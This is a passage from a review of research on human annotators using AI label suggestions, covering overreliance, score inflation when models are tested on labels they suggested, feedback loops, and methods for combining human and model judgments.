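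Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which such designs may have worsened automation bias. An extra step probably helps only if people use it to examine the case, and those who find it a nuisance may click through it.

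### When explanations help

Explanations reduce overreliance when they make an error easy to see. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed some people the simulated AI's route through a maze as a highlighted line, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. The line reduced acceptance of wrong exits in the largest mazes but made no clear difference in medium mazes or in small ones, which were easy to solve without it.

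The form of the explanation mattered too. Written directions such as "left, up, right" gave the same route, but people had to trace it through the maze, and the directions did not reduce overreliance. In a small follow-up where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit.

These results help show why explanations failed in other studies. In the meal experiment, people who immediately saw an explanation followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 64% of the time. The explanation described the flavour and carbohydrate content of possible replacements, but the AI's mistake was to overlook an ingredient on the plate, so checking the explanation would not have exposed the error. The document experts also did worst when a wrong verdict came with supporting detail.

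An explanation is therefore worth adding if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task unaided. A quotation that a coder can compare with the record may meet this standard. A written argument for a code probably does not, because the coder has to read both the argument and the record. The maze experiment was also unusually favourable to explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, whereas a real model can quote a record accurately and still choose the wrong code.

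### Paying for accuracy

The evidence on bonuses is mixed. Beck and colleagues found that their bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on how often people accepted wrong suggestions. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unassisted raters who were offered the same bonus.

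In the maze experiment, by contrast, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Beck and colleagues' workers had to finish in the top 10% to earn a bonus, rather than earning one for each correct answer. The tasks also differed. Anyone can solve a maze with enough effort, but extra effort is less useful to someone who doesn't understand the rules for reporting emissions. Payment may therefore help when people could find the error but don't bother to look. None of the three experiments tested this explanation.

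### A second pass for missing labels

In multi-label work, a model's suggestions can also help after the annotator has finished. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a project at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators decided which of nine labels, such as "parent", "vegetarian" and "elderly", applied to the speaker of a short text. The project relabelled texts in 11 languages, drawn from about 195,000 that people had labelled earlier.

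The team first used the language model GPT-4o to find patterns in sample texts, and experts turned these patterns into more detailed guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labelled a larger sample. From this sample, the team chose about twice as many texts where Claude's label differed from the original as texts where the two matched. One annotator per language relabelled the chosen texts without seeing Claude's labels. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the annotator's label differed from Claude's, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

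The original annotators rarely added a wrong label but often missed a correct one. Measured against the final labels, their precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but their recall was often only about 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female". For example, they did not assign "vegetarian" to an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model labelled correctly.

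These figures overstate how many labels were missing from the whole collection, because the team chose texts where the model disagreed with people. The guidelines had also changed to include, for instance, professional and financial responsibilities in the definition of "adult", so some apparent omissions may have been correct under the old rules. The project had no comparison group that saw the model's labels first, so it does not show how much hiding them improved the result.

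The model's additions still needed checking because it sometimes based a label on a single word. For example, it labelled a speaker as a parent because the text mentioned someone else's "mom".

Showing suggestions only after the annotator has worked alone could avoid the omissions that pre-filled labels can cause. In the earlier example with ten correct labels, an annotator working alone found seven and added a false one. The model suggested six correct labels, two of which she had missed, and two false ones. With pre-filled labels, her recall stayed at 0.70. If she instead sees the suggestions in a second pass, without those she has already entered, she has four to consider. Adding the two correct ones raises her recall to 0.90. If she also accepts one of the false ones, her precision falls from 0.875 to 9/11, or 0.82.

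Showing suggestions only after the annotator has labeled a record takes more time, because she does the full job without help. It also cannot recover labels that both she and the model missed. Researchers still need to compare this method with pre-filled labels on the same records, measuring time, precision and recall.

### Planted errors with feedback

Another way to keep annotators alert is to plant wrong suggestions and tell them right away whether they caught each one. Beck and colleagues propose spreading planted items through a task and adapting the task to how well people detect them, but they did not test this.

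In one experiment, three wrong suggestions at the start did not make workers more careful, which suggests that planted errors need feedback to work. People in the noisy-photograph experiment used suggestions well, but they all got feedback, so its effect is unknown. A direct test would give two groups the same planted errors, tell only one group the correct answers, and compare how many new errors each group catches.

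For multi-label work, the planted errors should include missing labels as well as wrong ones. The organiser can remove a correct suggestion, as Levy and colleagues did to measure overreliance, and check whether the annotator adds the label. Too many planted errors could make annotators distrust a good model, and the organiser must correct any that annotators miss before the data is used.

### A procedure for using suggestions

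No experiment has tested the following steps as a package, and the use of planted errors in step 5 remains only a proposal.

1. Have some annotators label a sample without suggestions. Use it to find out where the model is wrong, which labels it misses and how well people do on those items alone.
2. Show verdicts where the model is reliable. Where it is often wrong, show evidence that people can check quickly, or no suggestion.
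3. If missing labels would do serious harm, have annotators enter their own labels first and then review the model's additional ones.
4. Make wrong suggestions easy to reject, and check whether people start rejecting right ones too.
5. Plant a few wrong labels and gaps, give feedback immediately, and correct the planted errors before using the data.
6. Repeat the comparison with unassisted work after annotators have gained experience or the model has changed.

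## Subjective labels, and testing a model on labels it suggested

Competent people disagree about which labels are right on subjective tasks, so researchers can't count how many wrong suggestions people accept. They can still measure how far suggestions move people's answers. In most experiments, people's answers moved a long way towards the model's labels, and the model then scored much higher when researchers tested it on those answers.

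### When competent people disagree

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, or because they apply different but defensible standards. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example of the remark "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator consistently calls offensive and another consistently does not. If a model suggests "offensive" and the second annotator accepts it, nobody can say whether this is overreliance without first deciding whose standard is right.

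Such cases can outnumber plain mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers. People disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were purely errors.

One way to identify mistakes is to ask annotators to review their own labels later. Chew and colleagues analysed a dataset in which four annotators judged how one sentence related to another in each of 500 pairs and explained their answers. Two months later, the annotators reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. Errors depended more on the sentence pair than on the annotator when the researchers counted every departure from the consensus as an error, but almost entirely on the annotator when they counted only cases where annotators rejected their own labels. Four people are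 too few to show how much annotators differ in general, but the error rate clearly depends on whether researchers assume each pair has one right answer.

Researchers can avoid this assumption by randomly assigning people to work with or without suggestions, then comparing how often each group uses each label and how often its members agree. Suppose that six of ten unassisted people call a complaint "angry" and four call it "disappointed". If a model suggests "angry" and nine of ten assisted people choose it, the suggestion has raised that label's share by 30 percentage points, whether or not "disappointed" was wrong. The majority label is the same in both groups, so a dataset that stores only that label would hide the shift. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) therefore evaluates models with measures that preserve the full distribution of answers, and separates items on which people agree from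 items on which they disagree.

### An experiment with 350 annotators

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara used this kind of comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment in which 350 crowd workers made 7,000 annotations of quotes from recorded community discussions. The main dataset had 200 quotes from New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic, with 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". A second dataset had 200 quotes from Boston about local problems, with 41 labels. Any number of labels could apply to a quote. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

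For the New York quotes, the annotators saw one of these displays:

- no suggestions
- GPT-4's suggestions as text after the quote
- the same text with a note that the suggestions came from AI
- GPT-4's suggestions already highlighted in the answer form

Another group saw text suggestions from a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B. For the Boston quotes, the researchers compared GPT-4's text suggestions with no suggestions.

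Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 gave to the New York quotes. With GPT-4's suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how they were displayed. All five chose 8% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

Majority voting can magnify such a shift. Suppose each of five annotators independently chooses a given label 45% of the time. At least three of them will then choose it 41% of the time. If suggestions raise each annotator's rate to 70%, the majority's rate rises to 84%. The real labels varied in how obvious they were, but the example shows that voting doesn't cancel the influence of a suggestion all the annotators have seen.

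Suggestions did not save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on each New York quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions for each quote, which may explain the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slowed people down. Assisted annotators reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested that understanding.

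The shift could change what a researcher concludes from the data. By majority vote, unassisted annotators labeled 4 of the 200 quotes as showing a speaker who had based health decisions on data, which made this the least common of the three personal motivations. With GPT-4's text suggestions, annotators applied the label to 19 quotes, and it tied for second most common.

Assisted labels also made both models look much better. The table shows the average F1 over the 20 New York labels.

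| Gold standard | GPT-4 | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from unassisted people | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Labels from people who saw that model's text suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models' answers were the same in both rows, so the increase came entirely from the change in people's labels. For the label "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the model may have understood this label differently from the annotators, who then adopted its interpretation.

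The assisted labels are not necessarily worse. Unassisted annotators may have missed labels that applied, as Duolingo's annotators did, and the suggestions may have reminded assisted annotators to include them. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to compare with, so they couldn't tell how much of the shift came from annotators adding labels they would have missed and how much came from deference to the suggestions. Their annotators were also crowd workers, and people who know the community or the subject might defer less.

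### How a score rises without a better model

Suppose a model's labels match 70 of 100 labels that people assigned independently. Other annotators, who would have assigned the same 100 labels without help, see the model's suggestions and switch to them on 10 of the 30 items where they would have disagreed. The same model now matches 80 of the 100 labels.

If a is the model's agreement with independent labels, and s is the share of disagreements on which annotators switch to its label, then:

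**Measured score = a + (1 − a) × s**

Here, that is 0.70 + 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.80. The better estimate of the model's accuracy would be 80% if all ten switches corrected human mistakes and 70% if none did, but it's impossible to tell from the score alone which happened.

The inflation can also rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model matches 75 of the independent labels. On the ten items where annotators switched, it matches three of the old labels and five of the new ones. Its score rises to 75 − 3 + 5 = 77, but it ranks below the first model, which it beat by five points on the independent labels.

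Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found such an effect with parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of a sentence. Five trained students worked on 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. They labelled each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two. The researchers made three gold-standard sets of labels for the same sentences. For one, students corrected labels that another student had assigned from scratch. For the other two, they corrected the output of the parsers Turbo and RBG. The researchers did not tell the students whether a person or a program had produced the original labels.

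The table shows how often each parser identified both the dependency and the relation correctly.

| Gold standard | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human labels | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored equally well on the human-made standard, but each scored clearly higher than the other on the standard made from its own output. Correcting Turbo's output removed 39% of its apparent errors, which corresponds to s = 0.39 in the formula. Each parser also scored higher on the standard made from the other's output than on the human-made one, because the two made some of the same mistakes. Testing a model on labels that a different model suggested therefore doesn't fully solve the problem. It may work poorly for language models that resemble each other, since in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment GPT-4's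 and Llama's labels matched each other (F1 of 0.62) better than either model's matched the labels of unassisted people.

Berzak and colleagues also checked whether the parser-based labels were better. A student who had not worked on the sentence ranked the competing labels without knowing their origin, and preferred the human-based label in 57% to 64% of disputes. That share was 74% to 85% when students had approved a label that only one parser produced, and 52% to 58% when both parsers had produced it. The researchers propose that people review labels on which several parsers agree and assign the rest from scratch. That would save time with little loss of quality, but errors that the parsers share could still inflate their scores.

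An earlier experiment found that pre-filled labels mostly improved quality. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two people tag parts of speech in English newspaper text, with and without labels from software. The less accurate annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1% with the best software, but the more accurate annotator's fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with a weak version that was right 81.6% of the time.

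Each of these comparisons used only 25 sentences, but the kinds of error differed. The better annotator's mistakes were more random without the software than with its best version, when they were more systematic and repeated the software's tendency to label past participles as adjectives. Copied errors like these raise the software's score when it is tested on the labels it suggested.

### Experts who assigned topics

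Expertise doesn't prevent the shift. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to the paragraphs of long interviews about AI policy in India. They chose from 20 topics and could assign several to a paragraph. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's suggestions.

| | Experts alone | Experts with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
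| Agreement with GPT-4 (Cohen's kappa) | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4's precision, scored on the experts' labels | 44% | 71% |
| GPT-4's recall, scored on the experts' labels | 58% | 80% |
| Words labelled per minute | 96 | 225 |

Agreement with GPT-4 rose for all four experts, but it went from 0.29 to 0.84 for one and only from 0.60 to 0.62 for another, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small probability that the overall difference was due to chance, but their test treats paragraphs as independent even though only four people labelled them.

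Suggestions may also have narrowed the list of topics. In an earlier stage, two experts drafted topics alone and two started from GPT-4's list. The first pair ended with 27 topics and the second with 12, though with only two people in each pair, much of the difference could reflect the individuals. All four then agreed on a final 20, including five that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance. Researchers who let a model write the label list may never notice such gaps.

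The experts worked more than twice as fast with suggestions, while Schroeder and colleagues' crowd workers saved no time. The speed figures leave out one expert who was interrupted. The expert who sped up most, from 87 to 330 words a minute, was also the one whose agreement with GPT-4 barely changed, so deference does not explain all of the speedup. Text length may matter more, since the crowd workers' quotes averaged 592 characters. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), experts who extracted details of events from text adopted 60% of the model's suggestions and took 25% less time.

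*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found in a small test that seeing a language model's suggestions changed people's emotion labels little. Two annotators corrected the model's labels for 40 texts and agreed with it 70% to 80% of the time. When they worked without seeing its labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team had them correct the model's labels for another 160 texts. Suggestions may do little harm where people already mostly agree with the model, but a test with two annotators and 40 texts can't rule out a moderate shift.

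### When assisted labels train the next model

Organisations often use new labels to train the next version of a model. If annotators have accepted some of the old model's mistakes, the new one learns them as correct and suggests them again.

Missing labels can build up in the same way. Suppose a label clearly applies to 100 records in every batch. Unassisted annotators assign it to 80 of them, and a model trained on their work finds three-quarters as many, or 60. Annotators who see the model's suggestions keep those 60 but search less carefully and find only 30% of the other 40. Each later model trains only on the latest batch and again finds three-quarters as many records as the annotators labeled.

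| Batch | Found by the model | Added by annotators | Total labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | – | – | 80 |
| First assisted | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Second assisted | 54 | 14 | 68 |
| Third assisted | 51 | 15 | 66 |
| Eventually | 47 | 16 | 63 |

The decline levels off because annotators still add some labels themselves. If the organisation tests each model on held-out records from the batch used to train it, measured recall is 75% every time, even though true recall has fallen from 60% to 47%. To detect the fall, the organisation would need labels from people who haven't seen the suggestions.

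Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a more severe loop using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays and a model that predicted which patients would die. When the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated clinician trusted it, they changed the patient's record to show a death, as might happen if doctors gave only palliative care. They then updated the model with the changed records and tested it on records that its predictions could not affect.

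If clinicians always trusted the model, its false-positive rate started at 20% and kept rising as the updates continued. AUC stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order, even as it classified more and more of them as likely to die. An organisation that monitored only AUC would have missed the problem. The increase was much smaller when clinicians were more sceptical, and slower when each update included the original training data.

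Rising accuracy doesn't rule out a feedback loop either. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied models that retrain on a mixture of new human labels and labels that the previous model assigned without review. As the data grew, both accuracy and bias increased.

### Keeping an independent sample

The main safeguard is a random sample of items that people label without seeing any suggestions. The organisation should use this sample only for testing and add new items over time so that it still resembles current work. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2025) found that GPT-4's agreement with human labels varied widely between tasks, even within one dataset, and concluded that responsible evaluation requires labels made by people. The people who label the sample must also not consult a language model on their own, or the sample will have the same fault as assisted labels.

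The sample can be much smaller than the full dataset. If a model matches 70% of 400 independently labelled items, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4.5 percentage points either way. This is precise enough to detect the inflation in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, but not to distinguish two models that differ by one point. On subjective tasks, several people should label each item, and the dataset should keep all their answers.

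If annotators give a first judgment before they see the model's labels, as in Gao and colleagues' Duolingo project, those first judgments can serve as the independent sample.

The organisation should also record what each annotator saw: the model version, the suggested labels, how the software displayed them, and whether the annotator answered before or after seeing them. It should note which items had no suggestions, because the lack of a suggestion can lead people to overlook a label. With these records, later users of the data can exclude assisted labels when testing the model that suggested them, or a similar one. They can also compare how often people use each label with and without suggestions.

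Hospitals face a related problem when a model's warning changes a patient's treatment and therefore the recorded outcome. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* warns that such records may be unsuitable for training further models. Vaid, who worked on the simulation study behind that warning, recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions affected, according to IBTimes UK's *The Unintended Pitfalls of Machine Learning Models in Healthcare*.

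## Whether to combine person and model or divide the work

A person and a model together are usually less accurate than the better of the two alone. They can beat both only if they make different mistakes and there is some way to tell whose answer to use on each item. Their mistakes usually differ, but a reliable way to choose between their answers is much harder to find, and most of the rules that researchers have tested improve accuracy little or not at all.

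### Two meta-analyses

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. Their October 2026 update covers only generative AI and includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents search for the papers, read them and extract the data.

Both analyses measure effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. If annotators' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.53 is a gain of 5.3 points. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers average effects on accuracy, speed and quality together, but equal values of g may differ greatly in practical importance.

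| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted people compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Assisted people compared with the better of person and model | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

The two intervals overlap, so the figures don't show that the shortfall has grown. In 2026, only 171 results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the model alone. Leaving out the eight most unusual of those experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. Both shortfalls may also be slightly too large, because when person and model are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment probably does so partly by chance, which raises the score the combination has to beat.

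The averages are a poor guide to any particular task, because more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

The most important difference is whether the person or the model does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that the combination beat the better partner by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short by 0.54 when the model was better. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. A simpler possible contributor is that people often keep their own answers, and they made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. Suppose a person is right on 60% of items and a model on 80%, and the person adopts the model's answer in a random half of their disagreements. The result is 70%, which is better than the person alone and worse than the model alone, even though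 the person used no skill in telling good suggestions from bad.

By contrast, the gain over unassisted people is larger when the model is stronger. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can achieve such a gain just by always following the model.

The type of task also matters. In the 2024 study, combinations fell short by 0.27 on tasks where people chose from fixed options, which include labelling. They came out 0.19 ahead on tasks where people created something, such as a text, though that lead could be due to chance. Showing explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 study, but in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 update, people gained more over their unassisted scores when the AI gave explanations. Crowd workers in the update gained less than other participants. These patterns are only suggestive, because the researchers tested each factor separately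 and didn't correct for the number of tests. For example, experiments with explanations may also have used better models.

Automated extraction adds uncertainty because an agent can misread an experiment's design and put a wrong number into the average, or wrongly exclude a paper. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. But a check of 30 papers could find no errors even if the first agent had made them on nearly 10% of all papers, and the two agents may make the same mistakes. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over unassisted people, perhaps because small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished.

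### When two judges can beat the better one

According to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), complementarity requires that people and models make different errors and that each tend to be more accurate when more confident.

There is good evidence for the first condition. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five image models sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person's judgements and a model's, and about 0.7 between two people's or two models'. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with language models. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and a model, and at 0.60 between two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

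When the person's and the model's errors are less correlated, each could correct more of the other's mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a person can guarantee an improvement if the model's errors are negatively correlated with their own. The correlations above are positive, so the guarantee does not apply.

Different errors are useful only if disagreements end with the right answer. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what this requires for yes-or-no decisions. Suppose the final answer never changes when person and model agree. The combination then beats both if and only if two things hold:

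- When the final answer follows the person against the model, the person is right more often than wrong.
- When it follows the model against the person, the model is right more often than wrong.

They checked these conditions in seven medical studies in which doctors answered first and then saw a suggestion from a real or simulated AI. In three of the studies, the combination outperformed both the doctors alone and the AI alone. The table compares one study where it did not with one where it did.

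| | Knee scans | Bowel endoscopy videos |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76% | 77% |
| Model alone | 80% | 73% |
| Doctors with suggestions | 77% | 80% |
| Doctor overruled the model and was right | 202 | 954 |
| Doctor overruled the model and was wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Doctor switched to the model and was right | 46 | 827 |
| Doctor switched to the model and was wrong | 21 | 540 |

On the knee scans, doctors who overruled the model were wrong more often than right, so they did worse than the model. The same was true in the other three studies where the combination failed, and the model was better than the doctors in all four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong model discourages people from correcting it.

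The counts from those four studies suggest that the cause was doctors overruling the model too often, not too rarely. They gave up only 9% to 15% of their right answers after a wrong suggestion, but kept 59% to 84% of their wrong answers after a right one. Having to answer first may have made them reluctant to switch. A further obstacle in tasks with many labels is that the person and the model can disagree and both be wrong.

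### Using confidence to choose whose answer counts

The simplest way to settle disagreements is a confidence threshold. An organisation uses the model's answer when the model's confidence is above a chosen level, T, and a person's answer otherwise. People work without suggestions, so they can't overrely on them. The gain over the model alone is:

**Share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy − model's accuracy on those items)**

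Jain and colleagues applied this rule to 1,918 sentences in their fact-checking study. They ran the model 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. With T at 0.62, people judged 280 sentences, or 14.6%. On these, the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time, and the model was right 60.5% of the time. The gain was therefore 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, which raised accuracy from the model's 87.7% to 89.3%. People improved the result even though they were less accurate than the model on the full set, where they scored 80.6% alone. The researchers chose T using the same sentences, which makes the rule look slightly better than it is, but the rule beat the model alone at a range of thresholds.

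The rule worked because the sentences on which the model had low confidence were much harder for it than for people. Xu and colleagues tested similar rules with GPT-5-mini on a wider mix of questions, including reading comprehension, expert knowledge and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, people's majority vote was right 49.9% of the time and the model 68.9%. The best rules reached 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers than the model alone, as mentioned earlier.

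The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The rules achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain. They kept the model's answer on at least 93% of questions, because its confidence did not separate its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. On the deception questions, its confidence separated them no better than chance.

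Shi and colleagues repeated the test on 3,957 questions, chosen so that both people and models would make many mistakes. People scored 62.5% and Sonnet 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so choosing perfectly between the two would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment method, and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, those rules averaged 0.3 points below the better of person and model.

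Even accurate confidence percentages may not show which items to send to people. A model that is right on 70% of items and gives every answer a confidence of 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish one item from another. The scores help divide the work only if right answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one has the higher stated confidence 73% of the time. That is well above chance, but it leaves many confident mistakes that no threshold would send to a person.

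### Helping people with the uncertain items

Organisations can also show people suggestions on the items the model is unsure about. In the test by Xu and colleagues described earlier, showing people two suggested answers raised their individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%, so people with suggestions beat it by less than one question in 122.

About two-thirds of the gain came from questions that the model answered correctly. When the model was wrong, 61% of people's answers still followed one of its suggestions. The gain was smaller when answers were combined by majority vote (accuracy rose from 35.2% to 38.5%), because voting had already removed some of the mistakes that individuals made without help.

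Shi and colleagues showed people a shortlist of three answers from Sonnet, in random order and without confidence scores. People's overall accuracy barely changed, but their answers became more like Sonnet's.

| | Without suggestions | With three suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

People's accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right and fell by 16.1 points on those it got wrong. Sonnet got 65.3% of the questions right, so the two effects nearly cancel: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = −0.8 points. The researchers did not design the comparison to prove cause and effect, so differences between the groups may account for some of the change. If the suggestions caused the fall, they removed over two-fifths of the correct answers that people could have contributed where the model failed. An organisation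 that plans to combine separate answers should therefore collect people's answers before showing them the model's.

### Combining the two answers mathematically

A threshold picks one answer and discards the other. A probabilistic method uses both. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, multiply the model's probability for each label by how often people give the observed answer when that label is right:

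**Combined probability of a label ∝ P(person's answer if the label is right) × model's probability of the label**

Suppose a worker files a phone company's customer inquiry under "roaming". Past records show how often workers choose "roaming" for each possible right heading: billing, roaming or network. Each of these rates is multiplied by the model's probability for that heading, and each product is then divided by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 100%.

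| Right heading | Worker says "roaming" | Unsure model | Combined | Confident model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 10% | 50% | 13% | 95% | 74% |
| Roaming | 80% | 40% | 82% | 4% | 25% |
| Network | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% | 2% |

Kerrigan and colleagues studied a method that combines a person's answer with a model's. The person's answer prevails only when the model is unsure. In tests on two sets of photographs, the combined error rates were 2.9% and 6.6%, compared with 4.6% and 10.0% for people alone and slightly more for the models alone. They found that as few as ten items with known labels could be enough to set up the method. Longer lists of labels are harder, because the method needs a table of how often people confuse each pair of labels, and that table grows with the square of the number of labels.

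The formula assumes that the person's answer and the model's are independent given the correct label. If the worker sees the model's suggestion before answering, this assumption fails and the formula counts the model's evidence twice, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did.

Steyvers and colleagues' method estimates the correlation between person and model instead of assuming independence. It also uses people's confidence, which they rated as low, medium or high. Information about confidence and typical errors helped most on the noisiest photographs. For these, the combined answer was right 63.6% of the time when the method used only the two labels, and 74.8% when it also used the person's and the model's confidence and typical errors. Asking people how sure they are takes little effort, and it helped about as much as modelling their typical errors.

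The researchers compared a person paired with a model against two people and against two models. A second opinion of any kind usually helps, so comparing the mixed pair with one person alone would have overstated what the model adds. The mixed pair often beat both other pairs, even when the model was less accurate than the person, but only when the person and the model were fairly close in accuracy.

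In a multi-label task, the same arithmetic could help find codes that coders missed. Suppose coders miss a certain code in 30% of the records where it applies and wrongly add it in 1% of the others. If a coder leaves the code out of a record but a calibrated model gives it a probability of 90%, the combined probability that it applies is (0.9 × 0.30) ÷ (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.99), or 73%, so the record is worth rechecking. If coders missed the code only 2% of the time, the combined probability would be 15%. None of these studies tested the method on multi-label work, and codes that usually occur together would complicate it.

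Organisations can also save money by asking people only when their answers are likely to matter. In *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers*, Kelly, Boyd and colleagues estimate how useful another expert's label would be before requesting it. On two medical tasks and two sets of photographs, this method substantially reduced the cost of experts while keeping accuracy high.

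### The case for separate roles

If people use suggestions badly, it may be better to give person and model different work. Rajpurkar and Topol argue for this in radiology. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three arrangements:

- The AI goes first, for example by gathering the relevant patient history, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
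- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The AI handles some cases alone, the radiologist handles others, and both work on the rest. A screening system might clear normal scans and pass on only abnormal ones.

The proposal is an argument rather than a test, and it includes a call for pilot programmes. Its best support is the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. An early abstract of that study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), concludes that unless radiologists can learn to use AI predictions better, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI help.

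The meta-analyses offer weaker support for dividing the work. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Their combinations beat the better of the two working alone by 0.22 on average, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 meta-analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons, but they may have differed in other ways. Dividing the steps of a task is also not the same as dividing the cases.

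One danger of dividing the cases is that nobody looks at the ones the model handles alone. If the model confidently clears an abnormal scan, the error stays hidden until the patient gets worse. An organisation can limit this risk by having people check a random sample of cleared cases without seeing the model's output. If they check about 300 cleared scans and find none abnormal, the organisation can be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of all cleared scans are abnormal.

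In multi-label work, an organisation could divide the labels between people and the model instead of dividing the cases. In the trauma study described earlier, software was better at detecting collapsed lungs and radiologists were better at detecting certain fractures, so each could handle the findings it detects best. But people who stop considering a label will no longer notice when the model misses it. Such a division would need the same random checks, done separately for each label.

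### When people know something the model does not

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites earlier warnings against assuming that a person and a model will complement each other. Designers should first name a specific reason to expect this, such as information that only the person or only the model has.

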